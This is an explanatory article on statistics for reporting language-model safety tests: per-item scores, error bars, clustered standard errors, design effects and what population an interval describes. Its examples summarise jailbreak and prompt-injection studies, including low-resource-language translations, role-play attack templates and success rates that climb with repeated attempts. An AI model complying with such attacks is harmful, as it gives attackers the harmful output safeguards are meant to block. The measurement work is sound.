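# Reporting Safety Experiments Item by Item: Error Bars, Paired Comparisons, Ranges and Released Outputs

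## What one average hides in a safety experiment

Safety experiments on language models measure how often a model does something its developer does not want. A researcher collects test cases, for example several hundred requests for help with crimes, sends each one to the model and scores the responses. Research papers, and the "system cards" that developers publish alongside new models, usually average those scores into one percentage, for example reporting that the model complied with 10% of harmful requests. Different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average. Item-level reporting means publishing enough about the individual scores for a reader to tell those patterns apart.

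### The table of scores

An item is one test case: a question, a harmful request, or a task for an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools). The results can be arranged in a table with a row for each item and columns for the circumstances in which the model was tested on it. The condition is whatever the experiment compares, such as the same model before and after safety training. The prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which the researcher inserts the item. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request later. Researchers who want to measure this variation collect several responses per item and give each response its own column. A sampling seed is the number that fixes the random choices, and the temperature setting controls how much randomness there is.

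Each cell holds a score from a judge, which is the person, program or language model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. In this invented example, 1 marks harmful output and 0 a refusal:

| Item | Before training, response 1 | Before training, response 2 | After training, response 1 | After training, response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Request 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
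| Request 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Request 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model produces the harmful output an attacker asked for. Here it fell from 40% to 20% after training, while the refusal rate, the share of responses that decline the request, rose from 60% to 80%. But the model did worse on request 5, which it refused both times before training and complied with once in two attempts afterwards. With so few responses, that could easily be chance, but a reader who sees only the averages has no reason to check.

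In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had another language model label each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average refusal rates, 78.5% and 79.3%. But the 20 responses to a prompt did not all get the same label on 18.4% of prompts for Gemma and 27.3% for Llama. Larsen also found that the labeling model's own inconsistency caused some of these changes.

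The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three models. The attack success rate was 96.0% with a keyword judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% with a language-model judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of one model's responses had only translated the request back into English.

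Researchers also collapse the table in different ways. Some report the share of attempts that worked, others count a request as a success if any one of many attempts worked, and both call the result an attack success rate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave an attacker 100 attempts per test environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded is a different number. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. One jailbreak scored 89% and the other 31% against the same Llama 2 model. The 89% was based on the highest-scoring of 392 responses per request and the 31% on a single response,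 so the gap cannot show which technique works better.

### Two models with the same 10%

Suppose the judge is perfect and everyone counts attempts. Two models each comply 10% of the time on a test of 200 harmful requests. Model A always complies with 20 of the requests and never with the other 180. Model B complies with every request one time in ten. A researcher who sends each request once should expect about 20 harmful responses from either model, and would report about 10% for both.

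An error bar on the average does not distinguish model A from model B. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a reported average over repetitions of the experiment. For pass-or-fail scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of items. With p = 0.1 and n = 200, that is 2.1 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Miller's version extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, which here gives 5.8% to 14.2%. Both models get the same interval because it measures the precision of the 10%, not which items failed. The interval is still worth reporting, and Miller noted that traditional question-and-answer tests mostly came without one.

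Asking again distinguishes the models. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For model B, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| Tries per request | Requests with harmful output, model A | Requests with harmful output, model B |
|---|---|---|
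| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% |

Someone who tries every request ten times gets harmful output from model A on 20 requests and from model B on about 130.

Model A is not necessarily safer, because if its 20 bad requests are the ones about weapons, an attacker needs only one try. The remedies differ. Model A's developer can find the 20 requests and train against them. Model B has no short list of bad requests to fix, so a limit on retries or a filter on its outputs would probably do more good. For people who ask once and give up, the overall rate is the same for both models.

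The same problem arises when agents do ordinary tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They propose a consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. With the two models' true compliance rates as p, model A scores 1, the maximum, and model B scores 0.64.

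Actual models tend to fall somewhere between A and B. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set. On each prompt, success grew with the number of tries as the formula predicts. But single-try success rates differed widely between prompts, and for most of the models, a tail of prompts with very low rates made the overall average approach 100% much more slowly than the success rate on a typical prompt.

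Developers' figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, allow a rough check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A model of type A would have stayed at 4.7%, while a model of type B, with a 4.7% risk everywhere, would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Opus 4.5 looks much like type B at ten attempts, but 37% of the test cases still held after a hundred. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where equal risk everywhere would give about 3%. The check is rough because attackers may learn from their failures, and Nguyen and colleagues warn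 that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks.

An average across test settings can hide differences as sharp as those between items. VentureBeat reported that the same kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

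A single model can move from one pattern towards the other while its average stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models, under 49 different settings. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries climbed steadily as temperature rose. Higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many prompts and raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough to produce a success over 49 tries. A test with one response per prompt would have missed the change.

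Nguyen and colleagues took one response from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 plainly worded requests, and none was harmful. When they took 100 responses to each request, at the default temperature of a popular tool for running models, their language-model judge labelled at least one response harmful for half the requests. Some outputs were incoherent, and an informal reading by hand put the figure nearer 42%. Either way, the initial 0% greatly understated how many of the requests could get a harmful answer if a user kept trying.

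### Where the call for item-level reporting came from

Researchers criticized the reliance on averages before the current wave of safety testing. *Not a Number* (Burnell, 2022) used results from the Animal-AI competition, which tests artificial agents on tasks borrowed from animal psychology, to show that agents with the same average can succeed and fail on very different items. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), written for a general scientific readership in *Science*, argued that averages make it hard to predict how a system will behave in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the item-by-item results others would need to examine that behavior themselves.

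Their best-known example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. In another example, an AI system for breast cancer screening beat six radiologists overall but missed cancers that all six had caught. They also observed that a plain average gives every item equal weight. That matters for safety tests, which often mix very different harms. In Larsen's data, the model complied with requests for copyrighted material 45.9% of the time, the highest rate of any category, and was most consistent on requests about self-harm.

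For evidence on withheld results, Burnell and colleagues cited a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. That figure comes from a 2018 survey, so it predates today's language models and says little about current practice. They asked for four things:

1. Researchers should break results down by the features of the items that might affect performance, and explain how they averaged.
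2. Benchmark designers should vary those features systematically and label each item with them.
3. Researchers should release every recorded result for every system on every item.
4. They should also release the items themselves, with their labels.

The article acknowledged that labelling items takes labour, detailed results take up space, and anyone who divides the data finely enough will find patterns that are only noise. As remedies, it proposed using larger and more varied test sets, correcting for multiple comparisons, and choosing features before looking at the results. It also accepted that privacy or practical constraints sometimes rule out release.

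Whether the four requests would have caught the difference between models A and B depends partly on what the experiment recorded. A breakdown by topic would expose model A if its 20 bad requests shared a topic. Model B would look much the same in every breakdown, and even releasing every score would not reveal its pattern unless the researcher had sent each request more than once.

Recording has become easier since 2023. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that takes the per-item table evaluation tools already produce and returns confidence intervals and significance tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) sets out a common file format with room for one record per item, and public archives of such records have begun to appear. The reporting practices themselves each keep some part of the table that an average throws away:

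- Stating the population behind an error bar separates expected performance on exactly these items from performance on the wider range of items they stand for, a distinction NIST, the US standards agency, drew in 2026.
- Clustered standard errors correct the error bar when items come in related groups, such as paraphrases of one request.
- Intervals designed for small test sets give a usable range even when a model fails on none of 50 items.
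- Paired differences subtract the score in one condition from the score in the other on the same item, so that how hard the item is largely cancels out.
- Plots with one point per item show whether a change in the average came from a few items or from most of them.
- Ranges over seeds, prompt templates and judges show how far the headline number moves when someone repeats the run, rewords the prompt or changes the scorer.
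- Quantiles give the value below which a stated share of the per-item scores falls: the median compliance rate is 0% for model A and 10% for model B.
- Releasing the per-item outputs lets other researchers rescore the responses and calculate whatever the original paper left out.

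## What population an error bar describes

Readers can interpret a standard error only if the researcher says what would change when the experiment is repeated. A researcher could repeat a 200-request test by sending the same requests again and collecting new responses, or by writing 200 new requests of the same kind. The average usually varies more with new requests, because both the requests and the responses change.

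The names for these two targets come from NIST's February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the exact items in the test set, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to them. In a safety test, the compliance rate or refusal rate takes the place of accuracy.

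### The two parts of the variance

Each item i has a long-run average score x_i, which is what the model would average over a very large number of responses to that item. Single responses scatter around x_i with variance σ_i². For n independently drawn items with one response each, Miller splits the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) like this:

Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

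Var(x) is the variance between items, which is large when the model nearly always fails some items and nearly always passes others. E[σ_i²] is the average variance of responses to the same item. Both contribute to the error when new items are drawn, but only E[σ_i²] contributes when the same items are rerun, so the variance of the average is then E[σ_i²]/n. Because Var(x) cannot be negative, the standard error for the model's generalized accuracy is at least as large as the one for its benchmark accuracy, and it is larger whenever its pass rate differs between items.

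For pass-or-fail scores, σ_i² equals x_i(1 − x_i), so the split is easy to work out for model A, which always complies with the same 20 of 200 requests, and model B, which complies with each request one time in ten. Suppose a model C complies half the time with 40 requests and never with the other 160. All three models average 10% compliance.

| Model | Between-item part | Within-item part | Standard error, same 200 requests | Standard error, new requests |
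|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 0 points | 2.1 points |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| C | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |

The last column is the same for every model because, with one pass-or-fail response per item, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p). The interval of 5.8% to 14.2% that models A and B shared is therefore for generalized accuracy. Model A's 10% has no error if it describes only these 200 requests.

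A researcher who sends each request once cannot separate the two parts. Sending each request twice allows a rough estimate of the within-item part, which is half the share of requests on which the two responses disagree. Model C's two responses should disagree on about 20 of the 200 requests, or 10%, and half of that is the 0.05 in the table. Collecting more responses per request shrinks only the within-item part.

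Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the within-item part prediction noise and the between-item part data noise. Wang criticizes researchers who rerun a test several times and report the spread as the only error. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would show the same gap. But if a model gets half of all such questions right, its score on a fresh random set of 100 has a standard deviation of five questions, so a gap of two is no reason to call either model better. Wang accepts reporting prediction noise alone only when the aim is to measure performance on those specific questions, as in a driving theory test with published questions.

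Confusing the two targets can make an interval too narrow or too wide. Suppose a researcher collects four responses from model C to each of the 200 requests and treats them as 800 independent results. The standard error comes out at 1.1 points, but the correct figure is 0.8 points for the same requests and 1.6 for new ones. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the wider population. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, adopts a pooled interval after checking it by simulation. With the questions held fixed and four fresh answers to each, the 95% interval contained the true value in 95.99% of 1,000 simulated reruns. Both are right, because Miller's warning concerns the wider population of questions and the MathArena check concerns a fixed set.

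The same ambiguity can arise with the bootstrap, which estimates an interval by repeatedly resampling the data. *Green Shielding* (2026) resamples question-run pairs as if they were all interchangeable. When each question has several runs, this gives roughly the pooled interval, which is usually too narrow to describe the uncertainty over new questions.

### How the NIST methods compare

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and then on 22 frontier language models. The models took three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but the calculations are the same for any pass-or-fail score.

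According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, three ways of analyzing GPQA-Diamond gave similar accuracy figures but intervals of different widths:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average: standard deviation of the results divided by √n | Too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Regression-free: average of question scores over several trials each | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
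| Generalized linear mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, with added assumptions |

The simple average's error bar is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty, even though the questions never change. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. "Significantly better" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper specifies which accuracy it means.

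Splitting the variance also reveals differences between tasks with similar average scores. Some of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" asks word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. The table task is therefore closer to model A from earlier, and the logic task is closer to model B. If both tasks had the same number of questions, a rerun would change the logic score more, while a new set of questions would add more uncertainty to the table score.

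### What a mixed model assumes

A mixed model is a regression that gives every item its own difficulty but treats those difficulties as draws from a common distribution. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) prints one in full. Several language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, and the regression for the probability p of a given answer was

logit(p) = α + β_i + γ_j + r_k

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, so effects can be added without producing an impossible probability. The baseline α, the language model's effect β_i and the question's effect γ_j are fixed effects, which the regression estimates one by one. The paper's effect r_k is a random effect, which means that the r_k are assumed to follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the regression estimates how wide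 the curve is.

In a safety test, each harmful request would have its own random effect. Suppose a model complies with a typical request 10% of the time, and the bell curve of these effects has a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logit scale. A request one standard deviation above the typical one then has a compliance rate of 33%, and a request one standard deviation below it has a rate of 2.4%. The average over the curve is about 17%, well above the typical request's 10%. A researcher who wants generalized accuracy has to report this average.

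The narrower intervals depend on the assumptions, which safety data may not fit well. Model A has 20 requests at 100% and 180 at zero, a distribution far from a bell curve. Many real safety tests probably also have a large group of requests that a model never answers. The formula above also assumes that each item has the same effect for every language model, so it would miss a request that only one model mishandles unless the researcher added a term for that. Keller and colleagues claim the gain in precision for statistical models that fit the data, and NIST notes that a mixed model offers some ways to check its fit. For a safety paper with a few hundred items and one or two language models, averages over items are the safer default.

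Besides narrowing intervals, mixed models estimate item difficulties, which can point to faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong. In a safety test, a request that every model answers might simply be harmless.

### When nobody drew the items at random

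An interval for generalized accuracy treats the items as a random sample, but safety researchers seldom sample at random. They write requests that they expect to cause trouble, or keep requests that have already caused it. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) selected 264 starting prompts by screening candidates on several systems and then having people check which ones suited rewriting as jailbreaks.

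This kind of selection can bias the average, and no standard error measures that bias. Suppose a team sends model C's 200 requests once each and keeps only the ones the model answered. It will keep about 20, all from the group that the model answers half the time. A second run on those 20 should give a compliance rate near 50%, for which the usual formula gives an interval of 28% to 72%. The rate over the original 200 was 10%, well below that interval.

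The statistical objection is much older than language models. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, criticized criminologists for computing standard errors from whatever data they had at hand. They argued that this practice assumes the process behind the data works like random sampling, which is a factual claim and usually a false one. They especially criticized researchers who assume a population that nobody could list or study, writing that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." Miller's framework assumes that questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, which is very close to the kind they criticized.

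Their simulations also show how much the usual formula can understate the standard error when one case influences the next. In one, a probation officer who has just cited someone for a violation is more likely to cite the next person too. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual standard error is 3.8 percentage points and the correct one is 5.8. The same kind of dependence arises when a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) follows a successful request with similar ones. Clustered standard errors account for this dependence when the groups of related cases are known.

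One defense is that the population is a modelling device for estimating how much the result depends on the particular items. This defense is reasonable when someone can describe how to produce more items. If a language model writes the requests from fixed instructions, a researcher can run the model again and get another 200. The population is then whatever that procedure generates, rather than an imaginary set.

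Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) define their population this way in *ASSERT*. Their pipeline for auditing AI systems combined six kinds of deceptive behavior with four conversational situations, and a language model wrote five scenarios for each combination, 120 in all. Another model then played the user in conversations with GPT-5.5, and a judge labeled 82% of the transcripts as compliant with the rules against deception. Three reruns of the same scenarios gave 82% to 87%. When they replaced the model playing the user, the rate rose above 90%, and they treat those conversations as a new population.

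They also state that the interval describes only the transcripts their design produces, and that more transcripts would only make that estimate more precise. A claim about real users needs a separate argument linking the audit to real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly requires, as a minimum for any safety evaluation, that the test inputs represent the inputs the deployed model will receive.

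Hand-written items need the same scrutiny, because they may fall outside the population the writer intended. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to state the distribution of harmful requests that an attack success rate is supposed to describe. They examined a published set of 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Adding a thousand requests written in the same way would narrow the error bar but would not correct this mismatch.

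Benchmark accuracy avoids most of these difficulties. *CleanScore* (2026) notes that once an auditor has tested every item in a finite benchmark, no uncertainty from sampling items remains, though the model's outputs may still vary. How the items were selected does not matter, because repeating the measurement requires only new responses to the same items. Benchmark accuracy is therefore the more defensible target for hand-picked attacks, for a list of specific requests that a model must refuse, and for checking whether an update changed a model's behavior on a fixed test. The claim can then cover only those items. Some red-teaming needs no interval because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, its purpose is often to show that a harmful output is possible.

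Wang's objection still matters because most readers want to know about requests outside the test. An interval for generalized accuracy can help them by showing how uncertain the result would be if the items were a random sample. This is often the minimum uncertainty, but a test that deliberately balances its topics can have less sampling error than the simple formula gives.

A paper can report both intervals in one sentence. For model C, with two responses to each request, the sentence could read: "The model complied 10% of the time on these 200 requests (95% interval 7.8% to 12.2% for fresh responses to the same requests, or 6.5% to 13.5% if the requests were a random sample of similar ones)."

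## Standard errors when test items come in groups

An interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the researcher drew each item independently, but many safety tests contain groups of near-copies. A team might write 50 harmful requests in ten wordings each, or collect several responses to every prompt. If a model refuses one wording of a request for a bomb recipe, it will probably refuse the next wording too, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of a new request would. A cluster is a group of scores that tend to move together like this. The naive standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), treats every score as independent, so it is usually too small for clustered data.

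### The clustered formula, term by term

Miller corrects for this by adding one term to the naive error:

SE_clustered = √( SE_naive² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

n is the total number of scores, s̄ is their average, and s_ic is the score of item i in cluster c. For every pair of different items in the same cluster, the formula multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. The product is positive when both scores are on the same side of the average and negative when they are on opposite sides. The formula omits pairs from different clusters because it assumes that clusters are independent.

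If the 50 requests in ten wordings have an attack success rate of 20% over the 500 scores, the naive standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or 1.8 percentage points. Suppose the wording makes no difference, so ten requests succeed in every wording and the other 40 always fail. Each pair of scores within a successful request then contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each pair within a refused request contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. With 90 ordered pairs per request, the sum is 720, and dividing by 500² gives 0.00288. Adding the naive variance of 0.00032 and taking the square root gives 5.7 points. This equals the naive error for 50 independent scores, so the extra wordings have not made the estimate more precise.

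At the opposite limit, the wordings of a request succeed or fail independently. The positive and negative products then cancel on average, and the standard error stays near 1.8 points. Miller describes the formula as a "sliding scale" between these limits.

When every cluster has the same size, a simpler method is to average the scores within each request and compute an ordinary standard error from the 50 averages. The result is the same apart from a small correction for the number of clusters. The *evalci* library uses a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters instead of single scores.

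Miller compared the two standard errors on three tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM gives the same math problems in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
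| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Of the three, MGSM most resembles a safety test with paraphrased requests. Its naive interval is only slightly more than half as wide as it should be.

A mixed model with a random effect for each cluster is an alternative to Miller's formula. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the two methods agree when all pairs of items within a cluster are equally correlated. If items are much more correlated in some clusters than in others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model uses a single pooled correlation for all clusters.

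### The design effect

The design effect expresses the loss of information as a single multiplier. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed it for surveys in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance under simple random sampling. For clusters of equal size m, it is

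design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would carry the same information.

If half the variance in the example lies between requests, ρ is 0.5 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error rises from 1.8 points to about 4.2, and the 95% interval widens from 16.5–23.5% to 11.8–28.2%. Other correlations give these results for the same 500 scores:

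| Within-request correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 2.5 points |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 154 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 5.7 points |

Extra wordings of the same request soon help very little. At ρ = 0.5, going from ten wordings per request to 20 doubles the number of scores to 1,000 but lowers the standard error only from 4.2 points to 4.1. Collecting 1,000 scores from 100 requests in ten wordings each lowers it to 3.0 points.

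Repeated responses to one item also form a cluster. For model C, ρ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, so with four responses per request the design effect is 2.3. This explains the gap between its pooled standard error of 1.1 points and the correct 1.6.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and measured correlations vary a lot. Miller's MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of one problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustered and naive errors were practically identical for votes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Users there almost never repeat a prompt.

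*RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biological research prompts, attributes only 2.2% of the variance to the prompt. That figure may not apply to a test of one model, because the data cover several models, and differences between them add to the total variance and so reduce the prompt's share. The paper also reports a between-prompt variance of 0.405 on the log-odds scale, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.11 under the usual convention for logistic models. A researcher planning a test should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot with the same model and the same kind of rewording, and report how the estimate was made.

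### Choosing the cluster

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether to adjust depends on the study's design. Clustering matters if the researcher sampled groups and then units within them, or assigned a treatment to whole groups. In the running example, the researcher wrote requests and then reworded them, so the request is the cluster. Collecting five responses to each wording would not change this, because those responses still belong to the same request.

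Harm categories such as weapons or fraud are usually not clusters. If the researcher draws conclusions only about a fixed list of categories, a repetition of the study would use the same list, so the categories are not a random sample. They become clusters only when the researcher wants them to represent categories outside the test.

This distinction can change an error bar greatly because categories tend to be large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, into its 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each, and examined score differences between models in neighboring ranks. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the clusters were so large that the median design effect was still 1.88. The design effect was 31.5 for one pair of models whose gap came mainly from particular subjects.

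In adaptive red-teaming, the natural cluster is much larger than a single request. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last response, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires restarting the procedure with a different operator or seed and no shared information.

Clusters sometimes sit inside larger clusters, as when several requests come from the same writer. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), reviews simulations in which the researcher clusters at the wrong level. If the clusters are too small, tests produce false positives far more often than they should, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows without new clusters. Clusters that are too large reduce precision and, when there are few of them, also cause some false positives.

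The guide discusses two rules of thumb for choosing clusters. One is to use the largest feasible clusters, which is risky if that leaves only a handful of them. The more cautious rule is to compute the standard error at each plausible level of clustering and report the largest. For a safety test, this takes little extra work because it requires no new responses.

### When requests and attack templates cross

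Each paraphrase belongs to one request, but an attack template, such as a role-play story with a slot for the harmful request, can be applied to every request. Fifty requests in ten templates also give 500 scores, but each score belongs to two clusters, one for its request and one for its template.

Clustering by request alone can miss all the uncertainty that comes from the choice of templates. If two of the ten templates always succeed and the other eight never do, every request scores exactly 20%, so the standard error clustered by request is zero. That is correct for a claim about these ten templates, because new requests would also score 20%. But if the templates stand for the many others an attacker might write, the test contains only ten independent results, and clustering by template gives a standard error of 12.6 points.

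Two-way clustering accounts for both sources of dependence. With one score for each combination of request and template, the usual calculation is

variance = variance clustered by request + variance clustered by template − naive variance

Both clustered variances include each score's own squared distance from the average, so the naive variance is subtracted to avoid counting those distances twice. If the standard error is 4.2 points clustered by request, 5.0 clustered by template and 1.8 without clustering, the two-way standard error is √(4.2² + 5.0² − 1.8²), or about 6.3 points.

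*Framing the Narrative* (2026) studied how language models' survey answers depend on biographical details. It asked each of its 116 questions with as many as 2,700 biographical profiles, so it used two-way clustering, by question and by profile. The large effect of political ideology remained statistically significant after this correction. Several small effects of race and age did not, although the estimates stayed the same.

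The regression version of the same idea is a model with separate random effects for each factor. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides code for a regression with random effects for items and for sessions with the language model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats items and prompt variants as random, but only if all the variants measure the same thing. Polite rewordings of a question probably meet that condition, but a set of templates that mixes role-play, encoded text and foreign languages may not. If it doesn't, the average over templates is hard to interpret even with a small error bar, and it is better to report each template's success rate separately.

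### When there are only a few clusters

Two-way clustering with ten templates estimates the variation between templates from ten averages. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustered standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, when there are few clusters.

*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) studies how the order of training data changes a language model. Although it is not a safety test, it shows the problem well because it reports flat and clustered intervals side by side. Sweeney trained a model on two sources of preference data in both orders, edited its weights to undo the effect of the order, and measured how much of the resulting gap the edit removed. Each of the six original pairs of sources had 30 trials, ten from each of three seeds. A flat bootstrap, which resamples the trials as if they were independent, gave intervals above zero for all six pairs. A clustered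 bootstrap, which resamples whole seeds, gave intervals above zero for only three. For one of the other three pairs, the flat interval ran from 0.25 to 0.78 and the clustered interval from −2.31 to 0.83.

Three seeds are too few to establish that the clustered intervals are correct. Sweeney calls the percentiles "too coarse for formal 95% inference" and treats both sets of intervals as descriptive. Drawing three times from three seeds with replacement has 27 equally likely outcomes, and in one of them (3.7%) all three draws are the worst seed. A 95% interval cuts off only the lowest 2.5%, so its lower end is roughly the worst seed's result on its own.

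An interval can also be too narrow when there are few clusters. For one of Sweeney's pairs, the clustered interval was narrower than the flat one, presumably because the three seeds happened to agree. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) got narrow intervals from only five datasets and warns that they are not evidence of a large effective sample. It relies instead on whether the result holds within each dataset and when any one dataset is left out.

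Even 40 clusters may not be enough for the standard methods. In simulations with 40 clusters for *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), a bootstrap that assumes bell-curve errors was meant to cover all ten results in a family 95% of the time but did so only 90.6% to 93.5% of the time. A more cautious method using the t distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve, reached 96.4% to 97.6%. However, in a design with little usable data, it reduced the chance of detecting a ten-point effect from 11% to 4%.

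Standard errors are even harder to estimate reliably when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) collected 84 responses to each of 20 items. One of its tests on harmful compliance gave a p-value of 0.025 with the usual large-sample formula and 0.18 with a bootstrap that resampled items. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because the bootstrap became unstable when a resample contained almost no harmful responses, and the effect kept the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. The criticism of the bootstrap is fair, but the large-sample formula is still unreliable with 20 clusters, so the result is better described as suggestive.

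The simplest remedy is to correct the formula for the number of clusters, G. For an average, the researcher multiplies the clustered variance by G/(G − 1) and takes the multiplier for the interval from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Together, the two corrections replace the usual 1.96 with a larger number:

| Clusters | Multiplier in place of 1.96 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.27 |
| 5 | 3.10 |
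| 10 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 2.03 |

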